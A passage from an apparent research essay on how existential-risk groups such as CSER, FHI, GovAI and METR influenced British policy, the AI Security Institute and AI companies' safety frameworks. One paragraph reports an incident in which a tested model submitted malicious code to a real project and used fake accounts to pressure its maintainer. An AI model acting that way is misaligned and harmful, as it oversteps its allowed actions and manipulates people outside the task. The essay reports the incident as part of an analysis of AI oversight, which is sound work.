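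The bill's progress is easier to establish. In March 2020 the government said it would "not be able to support the Bill as it stands". Lord Bird and the group's staff redrafted it to appeal to a Conservative majority, and in May 2021 it came first in the ballot that gives peers' bills priority. The Lords passed it on 4 February 2022, and the UK Parliament (2022) records that the Commons received it four days later. The Conservative MP Simon Fell sponsored it there, but the Commons did not pass it. Lord Bird introduced it again in the Lords that July, and Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill 2022-23* lists that version as no longer before Parliament. No part of the proposal became law. Brian and Hilton themselves noted that bills like this are mostly campaigning devices.

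A spin-off effort in Scotland went further for a while. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, heard about the idea at one of the group's events and drafted a resolution with the staff's help, which her party's conference passed in November 2020. The SNP then promised a law in its manifesto, and the group's staff estimated that they and Whitford had done 95 per cent of the outside work behind the promise. By the end of 2025 Scotland still had no such law and no future generations commissioner. A member of the Scottish Parliament had introduced her own bill, but Hilton thought it unlikely to pass before the 2026 election. Hilton cut the group's share of the credit to 45 per cent, because other organisations had kept up the pressure, and lowered the result's rating from medium to low.

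### Claims made abroad

Cambridge's claim of "significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI has the least evidence. The university describes two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's expert group, and its supporting evidence is a copy of the advice. The copy shows what CSER told the Commission, but not that the Commission used any of it. The Commission also invited comments on the White Paper after publishing it, so advice sent at that stage could only have affected later legislation.

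Cambridge says CSER inspired Finland's government to commission a report called *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. The only evidence is a statement from a professor of international relations at Tampere University, and nobody from Finland's foreign ministry vouches for the claim. In Sandberg's account, which doesn't mention CSER, the report came out of a workshop that the ministry held with the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of the report's six writers, Haydn Belfield, joined CSER in January 2017, the month it was published, so CSER may have had some part in it. Neither FHI nor CSER has described anything that Finland did differently afterwards.

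The University of Cambridge's case study on CSER also lists influence on a papal encyclical. Partha Dasgupta, an economist and CSER's chair, helped to organise a Vatican workshop in May 2014, then urged the Pope in person to speak about climate change. According to the university, the report that followed "partly informed" *Laudato si'*, the Pope's 2015 letter on the environment. That may be true, but Dasgupta had been at Cambridge for twenty years when CSER opened, and he would very likely have been at the workshop without it. The case study credits the centre with influence that came from Dasgupta's own standing.

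FHI's most prominent mention came in September 2021, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Johnson compared humanity to a reckless teenager to argue for cutting carbon emissions before the climate summit Britain was about to host. In *The Precipice*, the 2020 book that made the comparison popular, Ord rates engineered pandemics and AI as far greater existential risks than climate change. Johnson brought Ord's words to a very large audience, but he used them to support a policy the government already had.

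Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. A UN report that same month, *Our Common Agenda*, discussed existential risk and proposed a special envoy for future generations. The report's timing and vocabulary are consistent with Ord having influenced it, but many people advised the UN on it. Brian and Hilton, who had also spoken to UN staff, called their own role "negligible".

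### *Future Proof* and the national risk assessment

The centres' strongest claim to have changed British policy concerns how the government assesses national risks, though this is less famous than the bill or the speech. The UK government keeps a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Departments use them to plan for floods, attacks, epidemics and other emergencies. Researchers from both centres argued in at least two reports that the method neglected rare but extreme events.

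Hilton and Caroline Baylon wrote the first while they were both CSER affiliates and staff of the parliamentary group. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published the second, *Future Proof*, in June 2021. *Future Proof* had eleven writers, including Ord, Belfield, Anderljung and Hilton.

FHI's history and the parliamentary group's report both cite a speech by Penny Mordaunt, a Cabinet Office minister, as evidence that *Future Proof* had an effect. Mordaunt was launching a public call for evidence on a National Resilience Strategy. According to Brian and Hilton, she mentioned CSER's and FHI's work and "cribs central themes from Future Proof". Hilton had helped write *Future Proof*, so was not a neutral judge of the resemblance. Even so, the two rated their influence on the strategy as "unclear" and said they had no evidence that it resulted from their work.

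The dates tell against giving *Future Proof* too much credit:

- **April 2020:** The House of Lords agreed to set up a committee on how the UK prepares for risks, which the parliamentary group had requested.
- **November 2020:** Cabinet Office staff promised in a private email to review the method of the national risk assessment.
- **February 2021:** The parliamentary group launched Hilton and Baylon's paper, with two senior civil servants from the field in the audience.
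- **March 2021:** The government publicly promised "to review our approach to risk assessment" in the Integrated Review, its statement of security and foreign policy.
- **June 2021:** CLTR published *Future Proof*, and the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject.

The government had promised the review three months before *Future Proof* appeared, so the report could have affected how officials carried out the review but not the decision to hold it. The earlier paper is a more plausible cause, and Hilton has a letter in which the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote that the work contributed to the Integrated Review. The letter may have been partly a courtesy, but it came from inside the government and named a specific document, which makes it better evidence than any testimonial in the Cambridge case study.

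The same goes for AI. In September 2021 ministers said in their National AI Strategy that they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. That is the vocabulary of FHI and its allies, and it would have been surprising in a government document ten years earlier. But researchers, companies and journalists had also been using it for years, so we can't tell from the wording which of them the civil servants had been reading. Weiss called this kind of slow spread of ideas enlightenment.

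Before writing the paper, Hilton would have put the chance that the government would review its risk assessment method anyway at under 10 per cent. Hilton later raised that to about one in three, because officials had agreed so readily that they might have been planning a review all along. Even that may be too low. Britain was in the middle of a pandemic that had exposed its planning as inadequate, which opened a clear policy window in Kingdon's sense, and many people were asking why the risk assessment had not served the country better.

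Hilton went back in December 2025 to check what had come of the review and found changes that were "incremental, although not transformative". The register now assesses some risks over five years, up from two, and officials seem to rely less on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The parliamentary group's paper had raised both points. The public register still omits very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcano. The Cabinet Office has a new head of resilience, but the post has no statutory powers. The government promised in 2023 to open the assessment to challenge from outside experts, but Hilton found no sign that it had. The rules on spending for long-term resilience have not changed.

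This is a change in policy, and it plausibly affects safety, since departments plan for the risks on the list. Whether any catastrophe is less likely, or would do less harm, depends on plans and budgets that outsiders mostly can't see. In 2021 Brian and Hilton calculated that the group produced one major policy success for about every £35,000 it spent. Both of that year's successes were promises. Four years later, Hilton downgraded the Scottish one to low and the risk review from high to a doubtful medium, and cut the group's share of the credit for the review from 85 per cent to half. Impact reports written in the year of a success are likely to need similar discounts.

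### Advice from the researchers

CSER's staff have drawn their own lessons. For *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes interviewed six CSER researchers, a policymaker and someone who brokers meetings between scientists and officials. They also surveyed nine colleagues and held a discussion with 26. Their advice is practical:

- Find out which official processes are under way, and time the research to feed into them.
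- Win over a few members of Parliament first, instead of courting many.
- Say plainly when a number is only an estimate, so that officials don't mistake it for the result of a calculation.
- Try out recommendations on former civil servants.
- When asking for more money for one thing, suggest what could have less.
- Follow a script when presenting to the Cabinet Office, and don't improvise.
- Afterwards, ask officials for their list of agreed actions.

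The record supports the first item best. The group's staff made the most progress with the risk assessment, which officials revise regularly anyway, while the bill, which needed new institutions, failed. The pattern was much the same in the American cities. The record also gives some support to concentrating on a few politicians, since the group had over a hundred members but its results depended on a handful, such as Whitford in Scotland. The advice about estimates is consistent with the experiments in which officials paid too little attention to uncertainty.

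There is no evidence either way on whether scripts, former civil servants or budget trade-offs help. Rios Rojas and colleagues based their guide on six engagements they considered successful, and without failures to compare, no one can tell which habits made the difference. They also define success generously. One of the six is "Creating a UK Government Bill", and its steps end when someone presents the bill to Parliament. The Future Generations Bill got well past that stage but did not change the law.

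The drawbacks, according to the guide, are that officials sometimes never use the advice, credit is hard to establish, and the work takes time from research that counts for more in job applications. CSER kept a spreadsheet of its dealings with policymakers, and Rios Rojas and colleagues proposed adding a column for the "latest status/final outcome". CSER was still working out how to record what became of its advice, though it had just told the national assessors that it had significantly affected policy.

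Hilton makes the same complaint about the whole field, where groups often report meetings and press mentions as results. Hilton wants organisations to recheck their claims after five and ten years, and funders to require it. Hilton also learned that a government promise is only the start, though other organisations had kept up the pressure after the group's staff moved on. This is good for the policies but makes the group look less essential.

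Brian and Hilton recommend pushing for ideas that a government might accept, because so many campaigners waste effort on ideas that no government would. They add that there is no benefit in pushing for things that will happen anyway. This advice is hard to follow because, from outside government, proposals that need a push look the same as those that don't. The more easily a proposal is accepted, the more likely it is that someone inside government was already working on it.

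## Do these groups matter more through people than through papers?

An official already working on a proposal may have learned the subject at one of these groups. Citations and adopted recommendations don't capture that kind of influence. GovAI now puts much of its effort into training people, and one of its founders is a senior figure in the British government's AI institute.

A group gains influence through people by training them in a subject that few others study. When an event such as the release of a startling product means an institution needs that knowledge within months, it has too little time to train anyone, so it hires from the few people available. The recruits then settle questions that nobody above them has time to examine, such as which dangers to test for, what counts as a worrying result and which outside experts to call. A recruit who wrote some of the group's papers may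 end up briefing a minister who has never read them.

This is close to Haas's argument that experts' influence lasts if they move into ministries. But the process can fail at any step. The demand may never come, the trainees may choose company jobs for the salary, or the recruits may find that ministers have already made up their minds.

### Fellows and secondments

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship. Each fellow does a supervised research project and meets people who work in the field. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI's annual report lists 81 fellows for 2025 in one place and 74 in another. Either way, fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place.

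A year after the fellowship, 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance. Some of them work at think tanks or at companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so fewer than 60 per cent work for a government. Most of the other 40 per cent are in graduate study, temporary jobs or other fields.

GovAI has built its first full database of former participants' careers. Also tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much the fellowship added. If 60 per cent of fellows but only 40 per cent of those who narrowly missed out ended up in the field, one year's intake, with about 80 people in each group, would probably be enough to detect the difference. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take about five years' intakes.

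Secondments put people into official work sooner. In 2025 GovAI lent staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates policy. Two of the staff supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. A secondee can change a draft before anyone outside has seen it. This is the most direct form of influence, but it is also among the hardest to check because officials rarely sign their drafts.

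GovAI also planned a part-time course for US congressional and executive staff in autumn 2026. Training people who already have government jobs avoids the uncertainty over whether an institution will hire them.

### From one researcher to an institute

The best-documented case of an institution suddenly needing such people comes from Britain. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of a new government taskforce on AI. The science and technology department, which hosted the taskforce, had roughly 1,500 civil servants. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), only one of them was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join that April.

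By September the Taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC); and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Taskforce had hired researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from small groups that study AI's dangers, including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping a post at Oxford. The Taskforce also worked with ARC Evals, which had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Two people from another non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment.

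Hogarth measured progress by adding up the research team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total went from three to 50 in eleven weeks, and to 150 by the end of October. This total doesn't measure results, and the staff had gained nearly all those years elsewhere. When a government hires a researcher from a non-profit already working on the problem, it moves existing expertise. Training someone new increases the total expertise available, which is a point in favour of fellowships.

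The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, because it could not match what companies paid. On a trip to California, Hogarth learned that AI researchers had been urging people they knew to apply. Personal networks probably matter most when an employer has only a few weeks to recruit and can't compete on pay.

That October the Taskforce hired Jade Leung from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance. Before that, she was GovAI's head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. Her GovAI staff profile, *Jade Leung*, says she helped to found and lead the organisation when it was still part of FHI, a university centre.

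In the same month, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said its purpose was to keep Britain and the world from being caught off guard by progress in AI. The following year the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported a team of over 30 technical researchers, with Leung as chief technology officer.

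Keir Starmer's government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, called the change "the logical next step", as quoted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, and the institute drew closer to the national security agencies. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, objected to the turn towards defence. It warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that using the most advanced models in national security creates serious risks of its own.

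The renaming shows that ministers can redirect an institute regardless of who works there, but Leung still gained influence under the new government. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* records that in 2025 she began reporting directly to Starmer while remaining the institute's technology chief. She kept a senior role under the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

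### The institute in late 2026

The institute tests many of the most advanced models before their release, but it cannot order a company to provide one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. They also note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies and that evaluators abroad use the institute's testing software. If the companies fixed the vulnerabilities, that is the closest thing to a reduction in risk in the British record, though a vulnerability in a chatbot is not in itself a catastrophe.

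In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The episode showed how much the institute depends on companies' goodwill, and that a foreign government can interrupt its access.

The institute has also made serious mistakes, which suggests that experts inside government need outside supervision too. In a July test that it ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October account of the incident reports no resulting harm. In *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, Kahn (2026) asked whether the institute was reducing AI's risks or adding to them.

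Ministers long resisted giving the institute formal powers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether it would acquire binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that it was a research body and argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later the government's position had begun to shift. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause in a cyber-security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

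MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want more than voluntary cooperation, which they argue offers no guarantee when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to see models or power to halt their deployment. But companies may share less with a body that can punish them, and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, where a British order is hard to enforce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and international research.

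On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that nobody has reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

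Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and published it. He then set out four principles for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027: human control, transparency, independent verification, and using AI for good. The principles are not yet binding, but the one on verification could place outside experts inside AI companies.

### Did their backgrounds change a decision?

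The most direct evidence of the institute's influence comes from Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who told MPs that his intervention "has come from the AI Security Institute", according to the transcript that committee member Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Few of the groups' own impact claims have support from anyone so senior. But Burnham also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and mentioned a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Byrne pointed out that the MPs' report had set out similar principles two weeks earlier. With so many people pressing for action, Burnham would probably have said something similar without the letter, though perhaps later and with less authority.

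To credit the small research groups, we also have to trace the institute's work back to people they trained. De Zoete, one of the letter's two authors, had advised a previous prime minister on AI. He came to the institute through politics, so the letter can't be counted as solely the work of GovAI's alumni.

Leung's own case is also hard to credit to GovAI. The Taskforce hired her for her work at OpenAI, and another company's head of governance might have done the job. GovAI may have made her career at OpenAI possible, but she was also writing an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance and might have joined OpenAI anyway.

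Leung's appointment does not explain why the institute's central activity is testing models for dangerous abilities. She was a co-author of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which called for such tests in May 2023, but the companies had promised the government access in June, and the Taskforce had made testing its main task by September, before it announced her appointment. If she influenced that choice, she did so through the paper. Rajkumar is a better candidate for personal influence. He was in the department before the companies made their promises, and Hogarth wrote that he had "materially influenced" the government's early work on AI safety, though Hogarth was praising a colleague and did not name a decision.

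The choice of subjects may owe more to the recruits' backgrounds. For the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the Taskforce planned demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, unpredictable progress and loss of human control. A team of ordinary security specialists would surely have covered misuse but might well have left out loss of control, which few people outside the small groups had studied. The Taskforce worked on loss of control with Apollo Research, one of those groups. The subject has outlasted two changes of prime minister and is central to the 2026 letter.

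Even here, there are other explanations. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement in which leading scientists and company heads compared the danger of extinction from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers could have asked for work on loss of control because of the headlines. GovAI's history of UK policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), traces British concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012 and to the progress of companies such as DeepMind. By 2026, incidents involving AI agents had given any competent security institute reason to study the problem.

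The government would probably have created and staffed a similar institute without the small groups. Britain has plenty of machine-learning researchers, but in 2023 few had worked on catastrophic risks, and the summit was only months away. The groups' most likely contribution was to help the institute start faster and take loss of control of AI seriously earlier. That could matter a good deal if the institute's early choices lasted, but nobody has published minutes or interviews that show who made them.

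In Britain, people seem to have mattered more than papers, at least for turning an idea into an institution. This comparison somewhat understates the influence of papers, because they helped form the ideas that the recruits brought with them. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* may have reached the government before its co-author did.

### When donors pay for government staff

If trained people can shape an institution's assumptions, whoever pays for them may gain influence that no voter approved. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places such fellows. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder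 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds GovAI.

Critics in the article feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also worried that licensing rules, which some people in the same network favoured, would protect leading AI companies with ties to the foundation.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that the money bought policy. They said that Open Philanthropy did not choose the fellows or their placements, and that fellows work for their host offices, not for the donor. The arrangement has a respectable precedent in the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. Congressional offices have few technical staff, and an office without a fellow may rely on company lobbyists.

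This defence answers the charge that donors give orders, but donors may not need to give orders to have influence. A foundation that pays for specialists in catastrophic AI risk, but not for specialists in discrimination, affects which problems an office has the staff to understand. But almost anyone who spends years studying a danger comes to think it is important, and an office can hardly hire experts who have no views.

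The reporting showed where the fellows worked, but not that any of them changed a bill. The critics' claim of influence therefore needs the same kind of proof as the groups' own claims of success. The programme's supporters can't comfortably tell donors that placements improve policy while telling the public that placements don't affect it. They could argue without contradiction that fellows help an office pursue its existing aims more competently. Researchers could test this by comparing an office's positions before and after a fellow arrived with those of similar offices that had none.

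In Britain, by contrast, the Taskforce was part of a department, whose conflict-of-interest rules covered its appointments. That reduces the risk of divided loyalty, but such rules deal mainly with personal interests and can't do much about a shared outlook. The field was also small enough for Christiano to sit on the advisory board while the Taskforce worked with ARC Evals, the testing arm of the centre he had co-founded. Recruiting people with different priorities is a more direct safeguard against a shared outlook. The Taskforce did some of this when it announced Leung's appointment together with that of Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing AI models for harm to society.

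## Have outside researchers changed how AI companies work?

Researchers have moved between the small groups and the AI companies for years, so "outside" is a loose term. Miles Brundage led a study of AI misuse at FHI, joined OpenAI in 2018, and within months co-signed the company's explanation of why it was withholding a new model. Moves like this make it more likely that a group influences a company, but they also make the influence harder to trace to the group, because a company that follows the group's advice may be listening to its own staff.

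### The *Malicious Use* report and GPT-2

In February 2017 researchers met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the conclusions a year later. Four of the 26 authors worked at CSER and three at OpenAI.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. The University of Cambridge told the national research assessors that OpenAI had delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

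The report contains no such recommendation. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might be right to delay publishing some findings, and whether certain kinds of AI research should go through a risk assessment first. They added that such measures might be premature, and that they wanted to start a discussion "rather than propose a specific solution". Their four formal recommendations were more general. Two were that AI researchers should take misuse seriously and that they should borrow good practice from fields such as computer security.

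OpenAI gave its own reasons for the decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It also quoted its Charter from the previous spring, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. It called the decision an experiment and didn't mention the 2018 report. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), the company had already spent two years on its internal policies when that report came out.

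The omission doesn't prove much, since Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote the report and signed the announcement. Allan Dafoe, then at FHI, commented on a draft of the announcement. The report and the decision probably both grew out of conversations among the same few people. If so, the network had real influence, but this is weak evidence for CSER's share of it. Cambridge's supporting statement comes from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, although someone at OpenAI would have been a better witness to why OpenAI acted.

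The company then released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to the full 1.5 billion. During that time, OpenAI monitored online forums and gave four research institutions early access, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). People on the forums discussed misusing the model but seemed to lack the skill to do it. One institution showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

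Cambridge also claims that the delay started a wide debate and changed behaviour elsewhere, and there is better evidence for this. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Dafoe, traced the debate to OpenAI's decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published a day after the announcement, quoted the 2018 report's recommendations and made a case for releasing the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had helped produce the report, thought that whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, it had handled the release badly by hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released a similar model in stages, and the company Hugging Face held one back.

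The delay could not have stopped others from building similar models for long. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to mainly hinder attackers with low or moderate skill. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model, either because the caution worked or because there was little misuse to prevent.

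Only part of the norm has lasted. In 2020 OpenAI did not publish its next model, GPT-3, and instead sold access to it through an online interface, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) recounts. Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying this arrangement, in which customers use a model without holding a copy. But selling access is also good business, and Brundage's group had warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served competition. The Partnership on AI later published six recommendations in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*. Many developers still publish capable models in full and without delay, so the staged release of GPT-2 did not become a general rule.

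### *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*

In April 2020 Brundage, by then at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how outsiders could check AI companies' claims about their own systems. It recommended stronger third-party audits, better incident reporting, and more work on interpretability, meaning methods for understanding how a model produces its answers. Dafoe, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung were among the co-authors.

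The University of Oxford told the assessors that OpenAI would adopt several of the recommendations, but didn't say which ones or by when. It also credited "researchers at FHI led by Miles Brundage", though according to the same form, Brundage's job at FHI ended in August 2018. Much of the credit therefore goes to an OpenAI employee for persuading his own company.

A promise to adopt "several" unnamed measures is almost impossible to break. Some of what OpenAI did later fits the report. By 2023, for instance, it had let ARC Evals test one of its models. But by then the company had other reasons to want outside testing, including government attention to its products. To show that the report made a difference, someone would need to know which measures OpenAI had in mind in April 2020, what its staff were planning before they read the draft, and when the company adopted each measure.

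### Safety frameworks

ARC Evals, since renamed METR, is an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of an AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. In September 2023 it proposed that companies decide in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano with much of the idea. Such a policy, now usually called a safety framework, answers five questions:

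- Which test results would mean that it is unsafe to continue?
- Which safeguards does the company need at each level of danger?
- When and how will it test its models?
- Will it pause if the safeguards aren't ready?
- How can others check that it keeps its word, and how may it change the policy?

If tests found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights (the files that hold everything the model has learned) from theft. If it couldn't stop users, it wouldn't deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would avoid developing further models with such abilities until its security improved.

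People who disagree about the danger can still agree to this scheme, because those who expect a catastrophe get a promise to stop, and those who don't can expect never to reach the threshold. The scheme depends on tests that can detect danger early without constant false alarms, and METR acknowledged that nobody was sure they could build such tests. METR also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation.

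Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal appeared. METR had been consulting several parties privately, so its influence came through conversations that outsiders can't examine. British ministers were also promoting "responsible capability scaling" that autumn, but Christiano was on the advisory board of their AI taskforce, so he may have influenced their version too.

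The idea spread quickly. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind actually took eight. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had signed but not published a framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

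METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

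The more burdensome an element is, the fewer companies tend to include it. A third of the frameworks have no conditions for halting development, though such conditions were the central promise in METR's scheme. The table also shows only whether an element is present. "Oversight" can mean a review by the company's own board, and a threshold can be so vague that no test result clearly crosses it. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons if it can give a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI judges what counts as meaningful.

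Governments have since made parts of this compulsory. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, the largest developers are now expected to write and publish frameworks for severe risks. This is probably METR's most durable achievement, since companies can't drop a legal requirement when it becomes inconvenient. The laws may still not cover the more ambitious promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its scaling policy voluntary.

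In 2025 GovAI researchers commented on the details of companies' frameworks and designed a procedure for compliance reviews, in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own policy. They also raised concerns about clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a model without them. GovAI reports growing demand for such advice from companies but does not name any clause that a company changed as a result.

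### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. On 24 February 2026, it adopted a third version of the policy, which no longer contains the commitment.

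Anthropic gave three main reasons:

1. Its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
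3. No company could meet the highest security standards alone. A study by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but has moved stronger security against theft by governments to its recommendations for the industry. In exchange, it publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead.

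METR's 2023 proposal already allowed a company to carry on if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, provided it told its board, its staff and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. In Anthropic's first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor be about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

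Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the third version, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also value the reports because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They suggest additions that would be easy to make, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

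The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports harsher reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any company's safety promises worthless.

The most revealing remark in Williams and Freund's commentary may be that they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. If specialists who study these policies for a living didn't expect the company to keep its main promise, then the promise was never good evidence of reduced risk, and its removal may change less than the headlines suggested. It does show the limits of GovAI's influence. GovAI had warned against tying safeguards to competitors' behaviour, and Anthropic made that link more prominent. (The new version also commits Anthropic to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, which Williams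 and Freund welcome.)

The old policy did have some effect. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and in May 2025 it activated these and other protections against chemical and biological misuse. It says the policy made this work happen faster. A company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the protections exist, they took effort to build, and some other companies have installed similar ones. They are the closest that safety frameworks have come to a fourth-level result, although showing how much danger they remove would require evidence of real attempts at misuse.

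Other companies have also revised their frameworks. OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. GovAI had worried about this kind of clause. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), which few of the other frameworks mention. Anthropic issued four more revisions between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the basic structure and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

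### Access on the companies' terms

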